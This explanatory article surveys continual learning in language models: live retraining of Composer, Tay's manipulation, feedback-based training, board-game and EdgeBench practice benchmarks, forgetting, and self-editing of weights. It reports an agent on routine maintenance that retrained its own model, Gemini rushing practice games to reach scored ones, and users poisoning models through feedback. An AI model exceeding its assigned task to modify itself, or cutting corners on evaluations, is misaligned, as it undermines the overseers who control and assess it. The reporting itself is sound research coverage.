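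Composer learns by itself in one limited sense. People didn't label each example or tell Composer to ask more questions or make broken tool calls. Composer picked up those behaviours in training because they earned more reward under rules people had written.

### What Microsoft disclosed about Tay

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, is the usual example of a machine that learned bad behaviour from its users. Microsoft took Tay offline. Within days of the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the chatbot's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). In the common version of the story, given in TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*, Tay learned its racist remarks from other Twitter users.

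In Microsoft's own explanation, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked. Lee did not explain what the vulnerability was or how users' messages affected Tay's replies.

Tay might have produced the same tweets by repeating text on request, by drawing on stored messages from earlier conversations, or because Microsoft had retrained it on those messages. Only retraining, which would have changed Tay's weights, would resemble Composer's cycle. The tweets alone don't show which of these happened, so Tay is good evidence that hostile users can manipulate a public chatbot, but not that its weights changed as people talked to it.

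### Learning from what users write next

Composer's rewards reduce each reaction to a number, although a complaint often explains what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a way to use the complaint itself. The method relies on the fact that a model can often correct a reply after seeing the user's objection.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method puts the complaint into the model's context and computes how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known about it in advance. The training signal for each token is

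log (probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Its signal is log 1.5, or about 0.4, so training makes it more probable. If the probability of the comma after it falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES". If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities and the weights would hardly have changed. Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2.5, with short hints in place of users' complaints. For instance, after the model called a tool that didn't exist, the hint listed the available tools.

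Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. When it was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller and its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Older OpenAI models wrote the replies in these conversations. Training a smaller model to imitate those replies lowered its helpfulness score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' reactions and not from copying the answers.

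The researchers also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. The user preferred short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent after 200. In another run, the user's preference switched to its opposite after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. A model given three compatible preferences one after another kept the earlier ones.

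But these users were simulated. In the summary experiment, a language model wrote the user's reactions and also judged the results. Real people are less consistent, and few would send 200 messages about summaries. The original model, when given a full description of the user's preferences in its context, did about as well as the adapted model or slightly worse. So for preferences that someone can write down, a saved note may work nearly as well as changing the weights.

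Some feedback should not change a model permanently. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) splits each feedback message into parts and sorts them by how they relate to the original request. If a user has asked for a short explanation, a correction of a factual error should change the model's normal behaviour, a request for a kitchen analogy should affect only suitable cases, and a request for an unrelated poem should have no effect. One small set of added weights learns the general corrections and another learns the conditional preferences, while the original weights stay fixed.

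Neither method removes the danger people associate with Tay. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interactions, because their method cannot by itself tell honest feedback from hostile. Composer's cycle is partly protected because each user supplies only a tiny part of the data and the company tests every checkpoint, but a coordinated group could still influence a behaviour that the tests don't cover.

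### Whether other companies do the same

The large chatbots do not appear to be retrained this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that developers freeze the weights of their most advanced models when they deploy them. The article says this is sensible for now, because hostile users could teach a constantly updating model to be racist, and even well-meaning users could cause it to lose earlier training. OpenAI has used ChatGPT users' ratings in training, but for a separate update, which it withdrew in April 2025.

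Other coding products also learn from use, but more slowly. GitHub has trained one of Copilot's models by reinforcement learning, using a grader that its staff designed rather than live reactions. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model received extra training on anonymised data from people's work in Cursor. The newest of that data dated from June and the model was released in August, a gap of at least six weeks, compared with five hours in the live cycle. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on simulated tasks and doesn't mention the live cycle. For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor and SpaceXAI started again from a larger base model.

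*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version, which extracts reusable lessons from a model's interactions with users and then trains them into its weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that before updating models frequently, companies will need reliable ways to keep out malicious data, protect privacy, test each update and undo a bad one. It predicts that frequent updates will spread first where there is a lot of valuable work and clear feedback.

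Programming fits that description unusually well, because people soon keep or delete the code a model suggests. Composer currently receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that as models work alone for hours, reactions will become less frequent but more informative, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

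## Language models practising a board game without changing their weights

Retraining improves Composer by changing its weights, but a model can also improve at a task without changing its weights if it has better text to work from. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested this by having language models play the same board game repeatedly and keep notes. The models it tested in July 2026 did not improve with practice, but some newer ones do.

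### How a model with fixed weights can adapt

The simplest way to improve a model's performance without changing its weights is to add useful text to its context, such as a few worked examples or the manual for a product that came out after its training. In a long task, the context eventually fills up. Software then replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction, and the model loses anything the summary leaves out. Many agents can therefore save notes in a file and read them later, much like a chatbot's memory feature. Suppose a model playing a wilderness game has a bad day because it ignored a predator. If it writes "deal with predators before exploring" and reads this before the next attempt, cautious moves become more probable, whereas a note like "unlucky with a predator on day 3" will probably do little. The model has to draw the right lesson, write it down and then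 follow it, and it can fail at any of these steps.

An agent can also store a tool. If it often needs to compare routes across a map, it can write a short program to do this and reuse it.

A model's notes can look strange to people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, plays the unfamiliar games in a reasoning test. Astra chooses which notes to carry forward and writes them in its own compact shorthand, such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". ARC Prize, which runs the test, could still explain that the notes recorded the level, the rotation of an object and the lengths of the mechanisms.

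This kind of learning matters for safety because companies test models before releasing them. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that such tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities if the model can later improve during use, including at dangerous tasks.

### Why Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test that uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes missions. The game is fairly obscure, so a model is unlikely to have memorised good strategies in training. It needs little spatial reasoning, so models with poor vision are not at a disadvantage. It rewards planning and careful play from turn to turn, so there is a lot to learn.

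The models play only the first five days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. These five days take an experienced person two to four hours and include 21 objectives, which players have to discover. The model receives the rules, a way to look up cards, a map and a folder for notes. In the current version it plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for practice, and the better of the last two counts as its result. The model has this information in advance, so it can experiment during practice without lowering its result.

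### No improvement in 30 playthroughs

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, from a version with 10 or 30 playthroughs. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 out of 21 an experienced human player had achieved. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier only because they started higher.

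Most of the tactical mistakes involved fatigue, which is the game's version of damage. A player who suffers fatigue loses cards from the top of the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The published figures fit a simple formula:

rounds in a day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

where 24 is the number of cards in the deck and the 1 would be a card that leaves it each round in normal play. An expert suffers about 0.6 fatigue per round and so gets 15 rounds a day. Random play costs 3.5 and gives about 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both suffered 2.1, which gave them about 7.7 rounds, or half as much time as the expert to complete objectives. They often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue.

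The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Counting only the main choices, there are 32 types of deck, yet every model used the same type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used only one type. From playthrough 21 to 24, Gemini even ended each game as quickly as possible to reach the scored playthroughs.

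Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, since the models also made limited use of good ones. A later guide with a recommended deck and specific steps helped more, so some of the difficulty was in turning general advice into moves.

The results also depended on when software compacted the models' contexts. In later tests, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when its context was compacted at 250,000 tokens instead of near its limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An outside audit by Generality Labs in July concluded that the benchmark "may measure continual learning" (learning that builds up over time), but that its setup probably held models back. The auditors found that models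 left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure.

### The card that gave Astra a perfect score

Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, such as the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential.

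This was legitimate play, and the best human player in Epoch AI's study had used the same card. But Epoch AI wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick", so it banned the card and removed it from the reference material. It also found that the ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models, which suggests that scores from before and after the ban are roughly comparable.

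The scored games come after eight practice games, so the perfect scores don't show whether Astra learned from practice. It might have discovered the card's power during the practice games and written this down. Or it might have seen from the card's text that the card was powerful and used it well from the start, in which case the practice added nothing.

To separate the two, Epoch AI calculates a learning score:

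learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs with no practice

Suppose a model completes 12 objectives after practice. If separate runs of the same model are told to score as high as possible right away and complete 9, its learning score is 3. If they also complete 12, its learning score is zero, and its result comes entirely from skill it already had.

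At the time of the July audit, models' learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 in one experimental setting, and other leading models scored between 2 and 3. Epoch AI stopped running 18 playthroughs as standard because the results were no better than with 10.

Astra's official score now comes from games played without the card. Since its release, according to Epoch AI, leading models have scored higher on average than the median human player and have occasionally matched the best human.

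Epoch AI has also added a version with several agents, because single models kept trying the same strategies. A lead model can play the games itself or hand them to up to four helpers, which can play at the same time. The scored games stay locked until all the practice games are over. Each helper can try a different deck, but the others can use what it learns only if they receive it as text.

### The first clear gains from practice

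Newer models have made the July finding out of date. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 is not on this list, perhaps because its gain of 5 objectives came in only one setting.

The human results come from a study Epoch AI ran in July and August 2026. It recruited 15 people with varying experience of games, of whom 13 finished, and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They played through a text interface built on the same game engine and could also practise before two scored games. They earned a bonus for completing at least 10 objectives, a level that Epoch AI then called "better than AI". The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

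The comparison between people's learning and models' learning is only approximate. People, unlike models, can't start again with no memory of their practice, so Epoch AI measures their learning by comparing their first two games with their scored ones. People knew that their first games didn't count and may not have tried as hard to score in them, which would make them seem to learn more than they did. Epoch AI saw no sign of this when it reviewed the games.

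### Twelve hours of work with feedback

Six days after Epoch AI's first report, the Chinese company ByteDance published a benchmark that seemed to show the opposite. *EdgeBench* (2026) sets agents 134 tasks in science, programming, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. Each agent can work for at least 12 hours. Human experts took an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which ByteDance recorded their time.

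The agent gets feedback from its own tests, which it can run without limit, and from a judge, which scores submitted work on hidden criteria and returns a result or a diagnosis. Five models each attempted every task three times, and their average scores, out of 100, rose throughout.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
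| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

In one task, GPT-5.5 had to recreate the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the detector data. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. Its largest jump came after the judge's feedback showed that the weakest part was its calculation of the speed and separation of the two objects that produced the wave. It worked on that part for an hour, and that part's score rose from 64.2 to 89.0.

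Progress on single tasks was often irregular like this, but the average over all the tasks followed a smooth curve:

score after time t = maximum ÷ (1 + (m ÷ t)^β)

where m is the time it takes to reach half the maximum and β sets how steep the curve is. If the maximum is 60, m is 2 hours and β is 1, the score is 30 after 2 hours, 40 after 4 and 48 after 8, so each doubling of the time adds less. For all five models, a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point.

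ByteDance's researchers explain the curve by supposing that each success makes others easier to reach. Progress would then be slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be done. This is plausible, but the close fit is weak evidence for it because several other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39.

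### Whether the agents learned or just kept trying

The scores in the table record the best result so far, so they can't go down, and they can rise by luck without any learning. For example, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the best of six rolls averages about 5.6.

To test for this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1.

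This is good evidence that the gains were more than luck. But an agent that works continuously keeps its unfinished work as well as what it has learned. If it has written half of a large program after two hours, it can go on to the second half, whereas an agent that starts again has to rewrite the first. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the 6.9-point difference came from learning. To find out, researchers could give each new attempt the notes from the previous one but not the files.

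### How both July results can be right

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both tested on both benchmarks, so differences between the models can't explain why they improved on one and not the other. The most important reason is probably what they could keep between attempts. In Earthborne Rangers, the board is reset for every playthrough, so a model can use its earlier experience only through its notes and summaries. In most EdgeBench tasks, it can keep improving the same piece of work. Scoring also differed. In July, Epoch AI averaged the final fifth of the playthroughs, so a bad game lowered the result, while a failed EdgeBench submission took time but didn't lower the agent's score.

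Feedback was also much more specific in EdgeBench, where the judge's scores showed GPT-5.5 which part of its analysis to fix. A model that does badly at Earthborne Rangers has to work out which of its many decisions was responsible, and the mistake may have been its choice of deck before the game began.

The models' familiarity with the tasks may also matter. Much of EdgeBench consists of programming, science and mathematics, which companies train models on heavily. Many of its games are also well known, including NetHack and Wesnoth (ByteDance Seed, 2026), which players have written a great deal about online. Epoch AI chose its game partly to avoid giving models this advantage.

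Time is a less convincing explanation. Thirty playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced person at least 60 hours, so the models had plenty of practice. A larger context doesn't explain it either. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, but in Earthborne Rangers it did slightly better when software compacted its context sooner.

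Whether both results count as learning depends on the definition. If learning means doing better later in a task because of earlier feedback, the EdgeBench agents learned. If it means using past experience to do better after starting again, EdgeBench provides little evidence of it, and Epoch AI's test measures it more directly.

### What doubles every three months

*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which different models made similarly poor first attempts, with an average score of about 7, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best score, though these models didn't always submit more often.

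The trend compares different models, each with new weights from its developer's training, so it does not show that any one model learns faster and faster. It also can't continue for long on these tasks, because a model that starts at 7 out of 100 can gain at most 93 points. Matching first attempts removes only some of the advantage of prior knowledge. A newer model may still improve faster because its training taught it more about fixing the kind of error the judge reports.

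Epoch AI's July report found no such trend in its own test, where newer models played better at the start but didn't learn more from repeated play. The later gains by Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models suggest that the ability to learn from repeated play has since begun to improve too.

### Lessons that do not carry over

A stored lesson is useful only if it still holds in the next situation. Some of the weaker EdgeBench agents relied too much on their own tests and made changes that seemed to help but did not raise their score on the judge's hidden tests. In the gravitational-wave task, most of GPT-5.5's late corrections also failed to carry over. The best agents kept a working version, changed one thing at a time, and returned to that version if the judge's score fell.

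Lessons from one task may be even less useful in another. A note about a powerful card is useless once the card is banned, whereas advice to deal with threats before pursuing objectives might help in many games. Epoch AI's scores don't distinguish between these kinds of note, because the models practise and are tested on the same five days of the same campaign. Testing a model with its old notes on the remaining 15 to 20 days, or on a different game, would show how much of what it learned was general.

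## Writing new knowledge into a language model's weights

Unlike notes, knowledge in a model's weights takes up no space in the context and is available for every task. Composer's makers change its weights every few hours, mainly to adjust its behavior rather than to teach it facts. Researchers have tried to add facts through further training, and in November 2026 a group let a model edit its own weights directly. Models also do a growing share of the research used to train their successors.

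### Why new training can erase old knowledge

In 1989, psychologists McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training. It happens because a network uses the same weights to produce many different answers.

Suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so for the input (1, 1) it gives the right answer, 2. An engineer then trains it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input number is zero, so the second weight has no effect on the error and stays at 1, while the first rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but its answer for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

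Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer for both examples. Training would have reached them by alternating between the examples, but it used only the new one. A company can likewise limit forgetting by retraining a model on old and new data together. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) accept that this works but consider it too expensive to do often.

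### Twenty invented facts

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model forgets when it learns one fact at a time. They used Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, and facts that Claude had made up, so the model could not already know them. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

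For each fact, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights, merged them into the model and moved on to the next fact. In one version of the experiment, the training examples repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, the researchers used 24 examples made up of rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, descriptions of one of its consequences, and contrasts with common knowledge.

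The test questions were new to the model. Some required it only to state the fact. Others required it to use the fact, for example to work out that a Zorvathine container could not hold liquid nitrogen because the cold would melt the container. Strict marking accepted only right answers, while lenient marking also accepted answers that stated the fact without answering the question.

After learning one fact by repetition, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. When they learned from varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Repetition had therefore taught them to recite the fact more than to use it. Eight times as much repetition did not reliably improve their answers to the harder questions.

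After being taught all twenty facts, the model trained by repetition correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen under strict marking, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46 per cent. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

How well a model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later facts, while the way it had learned the fact itself made no clear difference. The researchers found this when testing whether varied examples help by fixing each fact more firmly in the weights. They taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the training for each part separately. When the model learned the ten later facts by repetition, its accuracy on the first was 9.0 per cent if it had learned that fact by repetition and 7.8 per cent if it had learned it from varied examples. When it learned the later facts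 from varied examples, the figures were 47.8 and 44.2 per cent.

The size of the weight change may be part of the reason. O'Neill and colleagues note that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. An experiment that kept the size of the change the same would show how much the variety itself contributes.

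Even with varied examples, the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent over the twenty facts. On questions that required using a fact, the model got about 46 per cent right from its weights alone, but 77 per cent when the researchers put the fact back in its context.

### What remains of a forgotten fact

A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still hold some information about it in its weights. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by measuring the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact. This value is closer to zero for more probable statements.

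Suppose the logarithm for the Zorvathine statement is −30 before training and −10 just after it, a rise of 20. If it has dropped to −16.2 by the end of the experiment, it is still 13.8 above its starting value, so 69 per cent of the rise remains. The median was 69 per cent for the 54 cases in which a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact.

In 68.8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. For instance, it might have answered a question about Zorvathine with an invented fact about a planet. The researchers suggest that the model had lost access to the earlier facts without losing them completely.

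That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers did not show that the forgotten facts could be recovered from the model. Training on many odd statements might also raise the probability of odd statements the model has never seen. A comparison with invented facts left out of the training would show how large this effect is. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's failure to state something as proof that its weights contain no trace of it.

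### Google's "sleep" method

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a remedy for forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues had already described the remedy in detail in a paper, and named it after the theory that the human brain moves recent memories into longer-term storage during sleep.

The method divides a model's weights into blocks that change at different speeds. Fast blocks store recent material, and slow blocks store older material. Before an update overwrites part of a fast block, the model stops taking in new data and goes through a phase that the researchers call memory consolidation:

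1. Software calculates the update to the fast block but does not apply it yet.
2. It switches on a small set of new weights in the next slower block.
3. The model as it was before the update generates text. Training adjusts only the new weights, so that the updated model behaves like the earlier one on this text.
4. The update to the fast block takes effect.

The new weights can then hold what the fast block is about to lose, and the frozen old weights keep what they already held.

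In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes its own training examples about new material. Software trains a separate copy of the model on each promising example and tests whether the copy has improved. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write examples like the ones that helped. The paper calls this improvement "without human supervision", but the reward still depends on how the copy does on the test.

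Behrouz and colleagues tested the method by asking the model questions about passages that were no longer in its input. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with SEAL, an earlier approach in which a model also writes its own training data.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
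| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain came from dreaming. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that a model can use a fact better after training on varied examples, since the "dreams" are also new examples based on the same material. The improvement over SEAL was only 2 to 3 points.

This test is weak evidence about forgetting, because the model learned the 200 passages in a single training run, not one after another. A better test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in the model's pretraining data. The model had to learn one and then the other, and translate both into English. A version that relied on its context alone did far worse than when it learned each language separately, but a version with three stages of consolidation came close to the scores it got when learning them separately.

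That is encouraging, but two languages are a much shorter sequence than twenty facts. Behrouz and colleagues' method switches on new weights because they attribute forgetting to a model's limited capacity, but capacity can't be the whole explanation. O'Neill and colleagues' model had the same number of weights whether it ended at 1 per cent or 46 per cent, and the two-weight model forgot its first answer although it had room for both.

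### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, edited its weights without gradients. The researchers gave it access to its weights and asked it to improve at mathematics by changing them. Earlier in November 2026, another group had used a leading model to edit a much smaller one. Qwen3.5-27B instead edited a copy of itself, while the weights that did the reasoning stayed fixed throughout each session.

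A session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. The model can then write Python code to read or change the copy's weights, read its activations, or run it on problems. The model gets 20 runs. It can also run the edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds, which makes the comparison fairer.

In one session, 80.5 per cent of the model's practice answers had reached the length limit before they were finished, but 96 per cent of the finished ones were right. The model concluded, "my reasoning is sound but I'm too verbose". It first edited late layers, which mostly made things worse. It then took the activations in layer 8 for 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and calculated the difference between the two averages. This gave a direction, u, that distinguished unfinished answers from finished ones. It weakened this direction with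 the edit

new W = W − a u uᵀ W

where W is a table of weights through which the layer writes its output, u has length 1, and a sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the layer's output for some token is (4, 3), u is (1, 0) and a is 0.25. Multiplying the output by u gives 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4, which is the amount of the output that lies along u. The edit subtracts a quarter of that, which is 1, from the first number, so the new output is (3, 3). Because the edit changes the weights, it affects every later output without extra computation.

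The model chose a strength of only 0.05, which would have changed (4, 3) to (3.8, 3). Its accuracy on 490 problems it had not seen rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

### Eight more sessions

The larger gains came from a second series of sessions, in which software tested each edit on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model received the result before choosing whether to submit the edit.

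| Session | Edit | Decision | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | Submitted | +0.5 points |
| 2 | Reversed a direction in layer 63 | Submitted | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | Withdrew | None |
| 5 and 6 | Changed how fast some layers' memory fades | Withdrew after the check | None |
| 8 | Raised the same setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | +6.6 points |

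Session 2 used the same kind of edit as before, but with a strength of 5. In the small example, this would change the first number from 4 to −16, reversing the direction instead of weakening it. A simpler edit, in session 8, worked best. It added 0.5 to a group of numbers called the time-step bias in all 48 of the layers that keep a running summary of the text. The model's explanation is that this makes the summaries fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The edit clearly helped, but the explanation needs its own test, since Claude also gave a convincing account of how it added 36 and 59, and that account was wrong.

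The eight sessions were separate attempts. Each started from the model's original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The researchers write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, which is true in the order they ran them. If session 8 had come first, though, accuracy would have risen to 63.8 per cent and then fallen to 57.8 when the edit from session 1 replaced it. The average gain was about 1.4 points if the five withdrawals count as zero. The 6.6-point gain is far too large to be luck, but it was the best of the eight, and nobody has yet shown that these edits can build on one another.

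Smaller models from the same family did badly. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit. About nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed, and it described itself as a text model without weights it could change. The version with 4 billion weights tried many edits. Each left it unable to solve any test problems, and it withdrew them all at the end. The version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

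The researchers conclude that the ability to make useful edits emerges with scale. Their evidence is fairly thin, because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. Even the largest model withdrew its edit in its first session, and succeeded in a second that used shorter answers and so allowed more tests.

In a separate experiment, models of every size got one attempt at the same repair. The researchers replaced eight rows of weights in a copy of each model with strong random noise, and the copies then solved nothing. They told the models only that some values were corrupted. The largest model found that one table contained a weight 1,397 times as large as that table's typical weight, and it capped the extreme values there and in 19 other tables. Its copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. The smaller models' copies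 stayed at zero.

### What the researchers supplied

The model chose which layers to edit, which answers to compare and how strong each edit should be. The researchers supplied 3,000 practice problems with reference answers, software to grade the model's attempts, and the report on its unfinished answers that it received at the start of each session. They instructed it to look at wrong and unfinished answers first, find the cause and test any edit on fresh problems. They also gave it a function for the edit W − a u uᵀ W, but not the direction u or the strength a.

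The researchers blocked gradients and ruled out some shortcuts, such as making the model stop early regardless of the problem. In the later sessions, they also set aside the practice problems for the check before submission. They chose the 490 unseen problems and the statistical test. The model needed problems with already known answers to judge its edits.

### New knowledge or a removed fault

An answer that reached the length limit counted as wrong, so the model could improve its score simply by finishing more often. The published figures can be used to check whether it also became more accurate on the answers it finished. The original model got 57.2 per cent of its answers right and left 33.6 per cent unfinished, so it finished 66.4 per cent and got about 86 per cent of those right (57.2 ÷ 66.4).

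| Version | Correct | Unfinished | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| After the edit from session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| After the edit from session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The last column hardly changes, so nearly all of the gain came from finishing more answers. The edits seem to have removed a fault that kept the model from showing what it could already do. They are unlikely to have taught it any mathematics, since adding 0.5 to the same setting in 48 layers probably wouldn't store mathematical knowledge.

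A longer limit might have had some of the same effect. Only 5.6 per cent of the original model's answers ended in a loop, including one that repeated a single sentence 549 times, so most of its unfinished answers were just too long. The edit still has a practical advantage, because a longer limit requires more computation for every long answer.

Removing a fault is useful, as when a person learns to stop rechecking finished work, but it is quite different from learning a new fact, such as that Zorvathine melts in the cold. A few numbers can change a general habit, whereas a new fact has to affect the answers to many particular questions and leave other answers unchanged. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can write new knowledge into its weights by reasoning. People could easily inspect the edits, since each was a short program that named the weights it changed.

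Models can also change weights by running ordinary training. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an experiment in which an agent assigned routine software maintenance retrained the model it ran on.

### Models that work on their successors

A model can also help improve the next model's weights by assisting with research, such as writing training code, watching a training run for errors or analysing an experiment. This is probably the most important form of "self-improvement" at AI companies today, although the model's own weights stay the same and its successor gets its weights from ordinary training.

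OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for running trained models.

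These figures cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also makes clear. Researchers probably don't delegate work they expect an agent to get wrong, so agents might complete less than 46 per cent of all such tasks. If researchers have also started delegating harder tasks since March, the agents have improved more than the figures show.

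Completing 46 per cent of the tasks also saves less than 46 per cent of the time, because someone has to check the results. Suppose a researcher delegates ten tasks that would take three hours each, 30 hours in total, and the agents complete 4.6 of them on average. The researcher still has to do the other 5.4, which takes about 16 hours. If checking each of the ten results takes half an hour, the total is about 21 hours, a saving of roughly 30 per cent. The saving would be smaller if the researcher missed some mistakes and had to fix them later. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI itself describes people as "still central to AI development".

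Outside tests also show fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the length of task that a model completes half the time. They defined length as the time a skilled human needs for the task, and most of the tasks involved software. The best public models had reached about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

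Models can manage 27-hour tasks in METR's tests but fail at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, most likely because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software or a person can check. A task from a company's daily research, in contrast, may depend on code that only a few people understand, or on a goal that nobody has fully written down.

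## Replacing an aircraft collision-avoidance table with neural networks

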